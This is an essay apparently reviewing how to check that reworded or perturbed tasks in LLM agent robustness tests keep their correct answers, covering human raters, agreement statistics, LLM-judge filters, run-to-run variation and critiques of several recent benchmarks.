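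An LLM judge can answer the same questions. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) prompts a judge to check whether each of two questions entails the other, whether the new one omits or adds anything, and whether both have the same correct answer. AgentPerturb's verifier works similarly. But the tester can't tell from a prompt, even a well-worded one, how often the judge is wrong.

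Morris and colleagues highlighted the changed words for their raters, which makes a small edit hard to overlook. Highlighting helps less with a full paraphrase, where nearly every word is new. For a paraphrase, the tester can instead show raters each limit from the original beside the passage that should express it, and if there is no such passage, the paraphrase has dropped that limit.

### Known answers and agreement

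When raters reject hardly any rewordings, the rewordings may be good or the raters may have stopped paying attention. In a study by Romanou and colleagues, three AI experts rated paraphrases from GPT-4o on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. To check that the raters were using the whole scale, the researchers mixed in deliberately poor paraphrases, which made up about 5% of the sample.

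Agent tests need broken pairs that resemble real errors. A rewording that names the wrong city is too easy to catch. Better pairs change $300 to $330, "before noon" to "by noon", or "cancel, then book" to "book, then cancel". Measuring the share that raters catch separately for numbers, negation, scope and permissions gives the error rates that the published comparisons lack. By the sample-size formula, catching all 50 broken pairs shows only that the raters catch at least 94% of such errors.

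Unchanged pairs show how often raters report a difference that doesn't exist. They can also expose a faulty automatic method. Aksoy and colleagues used Gemma to turn each passage into a list of facts, then compared the lists with a program. Identical passages scored only 58 out of 100 on average, because the model extracted different facts from the same text each time.

Raw agreement says little if invalid items are rare. Imagine two raters who each flag 5 of 100 pairs but never the same one. They agree on 90 pairs, although they don't share a single objection. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

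$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater passes 95% of pairs, so $p_e$ is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$ and $\kappa$ is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A tester should publish $p_o$ and $\kappa$, the number of pairs each rater flagged, and the shares of broken and unchanged pairs that raters judged correctly.

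The instructions for raters have to stay fixed once rating begins. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had ten professional annotators score answers under differently worded versions of the same instructions. Agreement was 0.80 (kappa), and rewording the instructions lowered it by about 0.07. Human raters, like language models, are sensitive to phrasing, so any improvements to the questions should be made in a pilot round.

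### Which items to check

Researchers may want to check only the reported failures, because false alarms show up there. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) did this in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, for a project that ran some 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two other models. Three researchers divided up 967 reported failures and inspected them with the differences highlighted. Only 62% were real model errors. The most common cause of the false alarms was a faulty change to the input, which had altered the text too much or too little.

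Inspecting only the failures shows how many of them are wrong, but not how many passes are. It would also bias a corrected score. Suppose 20 of 100 reworded tasks are invalid, and an agent solves 64 of the 80 valid tasks and passes 10 of the invalid ones. Its raw success rate is 74%. If the tester inspects only the failures, 10 invalid tasks drop out and the rate rises to 74 out of 90, or 82%. Removing all 20 invalid tasks gives the correct rate of 64 out of 80, or 80%.

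Raters should therefore check rewordings the agent failed and rewordings it passed at the same rate, in random order, without seeing the agent's results. Checking the items before any agent runs has the same effect. If a reworded item is invalid, researchers must also remove its original version from the comparison, or the clean and reworded scores will cover different tasks.

### Setting automatic thresholds from ratings

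A large test set may need an automatic filter, and human ratings can show how strict to make it. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people judge 4,452 paraphrases written by two language models. A valid paraphrase had to keep the meaning, sound natural and make only the requested kind of change. One paraphrase failed on meaning because it changed an engineering candidate "for" a software company to a candidate "from" it. The researchers then tuned automatic rules to match the human judgments.

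| Kind of paraphrase | Accepted by the rules: share people approved | Approved by people: share the rules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| Different prepositions | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| African American English | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Synonyms | 66.6% | 90.6% |
| Active or passive voice | 42.6% | 72.4% |

After tuning, a third of the accepted synonym paraphrases and more than half of the accepted changes of voice were still invalid by the human standard. Some of these kept the meaning but sounded odd or changed something extra, so the share with a changed meaning is smaller. Even so, using one threshold for all kinds of rewording would be a mistake.

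Chataigner and colleagues chose the thresholds with the best F1 score, which gives equal weight to the two columns. Someone testing an agent has reason to favour the first, because a bad paraphrase that the filter accepts can cause a false alarm, while a good one that it discards costs only a little money to replace. The tester can fix the acceptable share of invalid items in advance, say 2%, and pick the loosest threshold that meets it. The tester should then check that threshold on a separate batch of ratings, because a threshold tends to perform better on the ratings used to choose it than on new ones.

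Raters should also see some of the rewordings that the automatic filters discard. In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), people approved more than 90% of the paraphrases that had passed the filters and rejected nearly all the deliberately mismatched ones, but they also approved many that the filters had discarded. The researchers accepted that loss because they had paraphrases to spare, but a tester with only one rewording per task would lose the task if the filters wrongly rejected it.

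An LLM judge used as a filter needs the same treatment. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had a newer model re-score paraphrases that an older one had accepted, in some cases prompting it to look specifically for softened or reversed statements. The share that the second model rejects is a useful warning but not an error rate, because both models can miss the same errors.

### Cost and specialist raters

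Human ratings cost little compared with running many agents on long tasks. Workers for Adversarial GLUE earned $0.40 to $1 per practice batch and twice as much per batch of ten in the main round. If the doubled pay covered the whole batch, five verdicts on one text cost $0.40 to $1.

Agent tasks take longer to judge. Rabanser and colleagues use 191 airline and research tasks with five paraphrases each, for a total of 955 rewordings. If three raters each spent four minutes on every rewording, the check would take 191 hours and cost about $3,800 at $20 an hour. The time and wage are guesses, and research questions that need a web search would take much longer. A cheaper plan is to have a strict LLM judge check every rewording and people check 300 of those it accepts. If they find no changes in meaning, that limits the share of accepted rewordings with a changed meaning to about 1%. For a benchmark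 as small as Gupta's, with 20 tasks, people can read every rewording.

Specialist tasks need raters who know the subject. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that when domain experts reviewed 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, for a second time, they revised the question, the answer or both in 17. Expert review can still miss defects. Nine specialists helped validate ScienceAgentBench, but its creators later confirmed 12 defects that an automated audit had found.

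Only some items in a technical benchmark need an expert rater. Most fluent readers can tell that "before noon" and "around noon" differ. But a rater who doesn't know statistics may well accept "variance measure" as a plain-English version of "standard deviation", and only someone who has used functions that compute these is likely to notice that the reworded task requires a different number.

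## Does the precedent carry over to agents?

Checking rewordings takes time and money, and a tester could reasonably ask why a problem with attacks on 2018 classifiers should justify the expense. The case for checking runs as follows:

1. A drop in success after rewording shows brittleness only if the correct result has stayed the same.
2. In the text attacks, researchers' assurances and automatic checks overstated how often it had.
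3. Many agent tests rest on similar assurances.
4. The drops they report may therefore be too large, and nobody can tell by how much until someone checks the rewordings.

The precedent implies only that an unchecked assurance that a perturbation preserves the correct result deserves less trust than it usually gets. An agent could still be as brittle as its testers report. Hardly anyone disputes that the correct result has to stay the same, but people disagree about whether the attack literature is a fair guide to agent tests, because the attacks searched for failures and most agent tests don't.

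### One rewording per task

TextFooler tried up to a thousand versions of a review and kept one that fooled the classifier. Gupta, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor instead generate a fixed number of rewordings and count every result, as do Rabanser and colleagues. An example with invented numbers shows how much this helps.

Suppose 5% of the rewordings are invalid, so that the stored answer key no longer fits them, and an agent fails 90% of these. It fails 10% of the valid rewordings and 8% of the clean tasks. Its recorded failure rate on the reworded tasks is

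$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.14$$

The tester reports a drop of 14 − 8 = 6 percentage points, but the real drop, on valid rewordings alone, is 10 − 8 = 2 points. Invalid rewordings account for two thirds of the reported drop, even though 95% of the rewordings are valid.

More generally, if $v$ is the invalid share and $f_{\text{inv}}$ and $f_{\text{val}}$ are the failure rates on invalid and valid rewordings, the test overstates the drop by

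$$v\,(f_{\text{inv}} - f_{\text{val}})$$

which is 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 points, in the example. The bracket can't exceed 1, so without a search the overstatement can't exceed the invalid share. If an agent loses 20 points and no more than 5% of the rewordings are invalid, at least 15 of those points are real. A loss of 3 points could be nothing at all.

So the precedent matters most for small drops, which are common among capable agents. Most leading models lost only a little on reworded τ-bench tasks, and noisy or reworded text usually lowered the scores of models in AgentRobustBench by less than 5 points. By the same formula, an agent that fails nearly every invalid item would lose more than this if many items were invalid, unless other rewordings made their tasks easier. A small drop is therefore mild evidence that the rewordings were mostly valid, as well as a poor measure of brittleness.

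### Fifty candidates per task

Now suppose the tester searches. The program tries up to 50 independent rewordings of each task and reports a failure as soon as one appears. Again 5% are invalid and the agent fails 90% of those, but this agent is sturdier and fails only 2% of valid rewordings. The chance that a single candidate causes a failure is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064, and the chance that at least one of 50 does is

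$$1 - (1 - 0.064)^{50} \approx 0.96$$

If only valid candidates count, the chance per candidate is 0.019 and the result is $1 - 0.981^{50}$, or 62%. The table repeats both calculations for other invalid shares.

| Invalid share | Reported drop without search (real drop: 2 points) | Tasks with a recorded failure, 50 candidates | Tasks with a valid failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 64% | 64% |
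| 1% | 2.8 | 77% | 63% |
| 5% | 6.0 | 96% | 62% |
| 20% | 18.0 | Nearly 100% | 55% |

With a search, the recorded failure rate rises by 14 points if just 1% of rewordings are bad. These figures are too high for real rewordings because they assume that rewordings are independent, whereas an agent that copes with one version of a request will usually cope with similar ones.

Having people check the reported failures doesn't fully solve the problem if the search stops at the first failure. At an invalid share of 5%, the first failure the program finds comes from an invalid rewording 70% of the time (0.045 out of 0.064). After people discard the invalid failures, valid ones remain for only 29% of tasks, although a longer search would have found them for 62%. The attacks on BERT had the same weakness because they also stopped at the first success.

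Some agent tests, including *TAI3* and Wang and colleagues' noise benchmark, do search for damaging changes. Testers also perform a milder search whenever they count a task as failed because *any* of several rewordings failed. With five candidates and the same assumptions, the recorded rate is 28% and the valid rate is 9%.

False alarms also occur when tests do not search for damaging changes. Cho and colleagues ran metamorphic tests without such a search, and nearly two in five of the failures they inspected were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind those tests, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the task and the kind of change. If the inspected failures were typical, false alarms made up about 7 percentage points of the 18% average failure rate.

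### Are modern paraphrasers good enough?

TextFooler chose replacement words from an embedding space, and raters judged that about a quarter of its swaps preserved the meaning. A current language model reads the whole request and can follow an instruction to keep every name and number, so its rewrites should preserve meaning more often.

The best models do much better, but quality varies. In *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, researchers had three models rewrite stiff, templated questions in natural language, then read 50 paraphrases by each. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B kept the meaning in 96% of cases, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%. Almost all the paraphrases were fluent, so a tester skimming them would have noticed little difference. Size was also a poor guide, since the largest model did worst. Because the researchers checked only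 50 paraphrases per model, the best model's true error rate could be about 12%, rather than the 4% they observed.

The kind of rewording matters as well. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) had GPT-4o reword true mathematical statements and asked models whether each version was true. Two annotators examined 15 rewordings that varied connecting phrases such as "if and only if", and found that 7 claimed more than the original. For example, "every number divisible by 4 is even" might become "a number is even exactly when it is divisible by 4", which a model would be right to call false. Removing the 7 bad items lowered the failure rate for this kind of rewording from 22.2% to about 11%. GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases for Rabanser and colleagues' agent test.

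Fifteen items is a tiny sample, and GPT-4o is an old model. But agents' instructions are full of the same small words. "Refund the order only if the item is unopened" forbids refunds for opened items, whereas "refund the order if the item is unopened" requires refunds for unopened ones.

Older methods also remain in use. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that marks students' answers, using an off-the-shelf text library to alter the answers. Synonym substitution did the most harm of all the changes. The researchers examined two answers that the model had wrongly marked down and found that a swap can change the meaning or break the grammar. Two cases can't show how much of the harm came from such swaps, but they do show that TextFooler's problem also occurs in a test of a modern model.

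Such errors are easier to find when the paraphrasing prompt also asks for a list of every replaced word, which a person can read in seconds. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) used such a prompt to get this list from Llama 3.3 70B along with the new text.

### Forgiving graders and agents that can ask

Another defence of agent tests is that the grader often checks only the final state, so a rewording can change the meaning without changing which booking is correct. If 10% of rewordings change the meaning and only half of those change the correct booking, then 5% of rewordings are invalid, and the arithmetic above should use that figure.

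This is an advantage over judging every rewording by its meaning, but it isn't unique to agents. A sentiment label tolerates even more changes in meaning, yet 44% of the failures that Huang and colleagues checked were false alarms. Agent graders tend to accept different routes and wording but require exact dates, amounts and names. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's grader, for example, failed models for writing "Miami, FL". So the grader tolerates the drift that was harmless anyway, but fails the agent if the paraphraser altered a price limit.

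One could also argue that an unclear request is a fair test, because real customers often write unclear requests and a good agent asks for clarification. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on realistic web tasks with noisy or underspecified instructions and found critical failures, which matter however the instructions were originally worded.

The argument holds for some reworded items but not others. If "no more than $300" becomes "not too expensive", the agent has an obvious reason to ask for a figure. As long as the simulated customer's script still sets the limit at $300, the original booking remains correct, and it is fair to fail an agent that spends $340 without asking. But if "before noon" becomes "around noon", the request still seems clear, so the agent has no obvious reason to ask. And in a single-turn test such as Zhou and colleagues' benchmark,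 the model must make a tool call immediately, so even a sensible question would be marked wrong.

Even a fair failure of this kind shows that the agent doesn't ask for clarification when it should. A developer who mistakes it for sensitivity to phrasing may train the agent on more paraphrases, which could teach it to guess more confidently.

### Subtracting run-to-run variation

Even if rewordings preserve meaning perfectly, an agent can look brittle when the tester ignores how much its results vary between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on 500 tasks that each involved fixing a reported software problem. They ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) ten times on each task. For each combination, the success rates of the best and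 worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

The typical standard deviation was about 1.5 points. If a tester compares one clean run with one reworded run, chance alone can move the difference by about 4 points in either direction (at 95% confidence). The real drop of 2 points in the first example would be indistinguishable from chance. Averaging ten runs of each version narrows the margin to about 1.3 points. Small benchmarks need more repeats. If the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used were as variable as these coding tasks, a single run would have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so running each original task five times, as they did, was important.

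Chance can make the measured difference between two success rates too high or too low, and repeating the runs reduces this error. With two other popular measures, chance can only make an agent look more brittle than it is.

Random variation between runs lowers the share of tasks that an agent solves under every wording. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, an agent running the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run but only 15.5% in all five runs. Requiring success on five rewordings that had no effect would therefore have lowered its score by about 19 points. That score should be compared with the share of tasks the agent solves in five out of five repeats of the original wording. The search over 50 candidates has the same problem. An agent that fails at random 2% of the time, whatever the wording, will fail at least once in 50 repeats of the unchanged request on 64%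 of tasks, so every valid failure in the table could be due to chance.

The other measure is the share of answers that change. Its correction is

$$\Pr[a(x') \neq a_1(x)] - \Pr[a_2(x) \neq a_1(x)]$$

where $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$ are the agent's answers in two runs of the original task and $a(x')$ is its answer to the rewording. The tester has to measure the second term and can't work it out from the average success rate. An agent that has an 80% chance of success on every task will succeed once and fail once in 32% of pairs of identical runs. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks has the same average and never disagrees with itself.

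Ambiguous tasks complicate this slightly. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions among the causes of variation between runs. If the original request has two readings, the agent may switch between them from run to run, so the subtraction removes some of the effect of ambiguity along with the effect of chance. The tester usually wants this, because the rewording didn't introduce the ambiguity.

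In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked AI assistants with web search to recommend products and compared the lists of brands. They measured overlap by dividing the number of brands on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.50 to 0.61 when they repeated the same prompt, 0.288 when the prompts differed only in what they call cosmetic ways, and 0.135 when the new prompt added a restriction, such as a country or a company size.

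The gap between 0.50 and 0.288 is too large for chance to explain. But the cosmetic changes include turning "what are the best CRMs?" (programs for managing customer relationships) into "recommend a CRM". If an assistant reasonably answers the first with five products and the second with one, the overlap can't exceed 0.2, even if its ranking of the products hasn't changed. Repeating the original prompt measures how much the answers vary by chance, but someone has to compare the two prompts to tell whether they mean the same thing.

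Thomas and Thomas dealt with both problems. They removed rewordings that their audit had flagged, looked only at theorems that a model had judged correctly in the original wording, and asked about each version eight times. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, changed its answer on at least one rewording of 37.5% of these theorems. On 35.4%, it got at least one rewording wrong in six or more of the eight attempts, so hardly any of this was chance. DeepSeek V3 failed this consistently on 4.0%. Each theorem had about six rewordings and counted as a failure if the model failed on any one of them, so the rates per rewording are much lower. Still, some models were sensitive to phrasing even after careful cleaning, just as the British spelling of "color" confused some of the early systems.

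### A gap of 20 points between rewording and formatting

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) makes the largest recent claim about rewording and agents. It compares paraphrases and synonym swaps with a second group of changes to a question, which consists of reordered sentences, new formatting and an added irrelevant sentence. Zhang and Guo applied the five changes to questions from three benchmarks, two of mathematics and one that requires combining facts from several documents. Ten models answered in two ways, either reasoning step by step or alternating between reasoning and actions. With some extra runs, this made 68 combinations of model, benchmark and method, which the paper calls cells.

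In each cell they counted how often the agent's final answer differed from its own answer to the original question. After they matched the two groups for edit size, paraphrases and synonyms changed the answer 19.69 percentage points more often than the other changes did. The gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells.

A small model, Qwen2.5 3B, wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and a slightly larger one, Qwen2.5 7B, accepted a version if correct solutions to it and to the original question would give the same answer. That is the right criterion, but no person checked the verdicts, and Zhang and Guo mention human labels only as a possible extension. Fixed rules produced the other three changes, and a program confirmed that numbers, units and question words had survived. Mistakes in meaning are therefore much more likely in the paraphrases and synonyms than in the other changes, and such mistakes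 would widen the gap.

Matching for edit size doesn't help with this. "Before noon" and "after noon" differ very little on any of the four measures Zhang and Guo tried: changed characters, changed words, length and embedding distance. The lack of repeat runs is less serious than it might seem. Chance changes the answers in both groups, which inflates each rate, but the effect largely cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

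Altered meaning could explain the whole gap only if at least 20% of the accepted rewordings were invalid, by the same reasoning used earlier to bound the overstatement. That rate is conceivable, because Qwen3 4B, a newer relative of the model that wrote these rewordings, changed the meaning in 22% of the paraphrases checked for *InfiniteScienceGym*, though no judge had filtered those paraphrases.

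But one of Zhang and Guo's results counts against this explanation. They held out an eleventh model, Qwen2.5 14B, and tested it on 200 questions per cell, compared with 20 to 50 for the others. In the four cells where they had predicted a clear gap, the gap averaged 1.08 points, against 13.0 in the matching cells of the original models. If a fifth of the rewordings had changed the question, this model, which was right about 81% of the time, should have shown a large gap too, because a capable agent should change its answer when the question changes. Assuming that the same procedure produced the rewordings for all the models, most rewordings were probably sound.

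Genuine sensitivity is then the more natural explanation for much of the gap, but it is specific to particular models. Without the cells that tested Qwen models, the average falls to 11.10 points, so the 20 Qwen cells must have averaged about 40. Apart from the held-out model, the Qwen models in the study have only 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the models tested are well behind today's best.

A third possibility is that the program misjudged whether two answers matched. A second judge model rechecked 1,486 decisions, apparently of this kind, and agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.50). The gap was positive in only 20 of 36 cells under the second model's verdicts. According to the study's earlier abstract, under the title *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, the result lost statistical significance under stricter assumptions, and the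 ranking of the cells changed when a different family of model wrote the rewordings. Zhang and Guo have released the rewordings, so anyone could have people solve a hundred of those that changed an agent's answer and count how many had changed the correct answer.

Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, found that surface changes such as typos hurt models most, while paraphrases by a language model did comparatively little harm and sometimes raised scores. The two results may be compatible because they measure different things, and a rewording can change many answers with little effect on accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, a rewording turns 10 from right to wrong, 8 from wrong to right and 7 from one wrong answer to another. Then 25 answers have changed, but accuracy has dropped by only 2 points. Zhang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, describes the same effect when irrelevant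 text is added to the prompt.

### Real failures that a strict filter hides

A tester worried about false alarms may filter perturbations so strictly that the test misses real failures. Hauser and colleagues raised this objection to the thresholds in TFAdjusted.

The valid rewordings that a filter removes are often the ones that agents find hard. Suppose all of a tester's rewordings are valid, and an agent fails 9% of the 90 ordinary ones and 40% of the 10 awkward ones. Its overall failure rate is about 12%, compared with 8% on the clean tasks. Filtering out the awkward ones shrinks the measured increase from about 4 points to 1, even though customers will still write awkward sentences.

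An LLM judge can have this effect without being strict. If the judge and the agent come from the same model family, they may misread the same sentence in the same way. The judge then rejects the rewording as a change of meaning, and the test loses the item that would have exposed the agent's mistake.

Using a language model to write the rewordings can also make a test too easy. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing may standardise the language of a question, or produce the kind of text that models prefer. Such paraphrases could pass every check of meaning and still be a poor test of how an agent handles a hurried customer.

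Discarding rewordings because models fail on them is the most direct way to hide failures. Thomas and Thomas flag a rewording as faulty if most models get the original right and the rewording wrong. This rule takes little work to apply, and it caught all seven errors that their annotators had found. But it would also flag a correct rewording that happened to be hard for every model. They also applied the rule to *MathCheck*, a published benchmark with 129 groups of questions, using four models. It flagged four paraphrases, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

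Thomas and Thomas take the new ranking as a correction. GPT-4o was the only one of the four models whose answers to the flagged paraphrases matched the key, so removing them was bound to lower its score relative to the others, whether the paraphrases were wrong or merely difficult. The new ranking is a correction if they were wrong, because GPT-4o had been getting credit for mistakes, but if they were only difficult, the filter removed evidence that GPT-4o had earned its second place.
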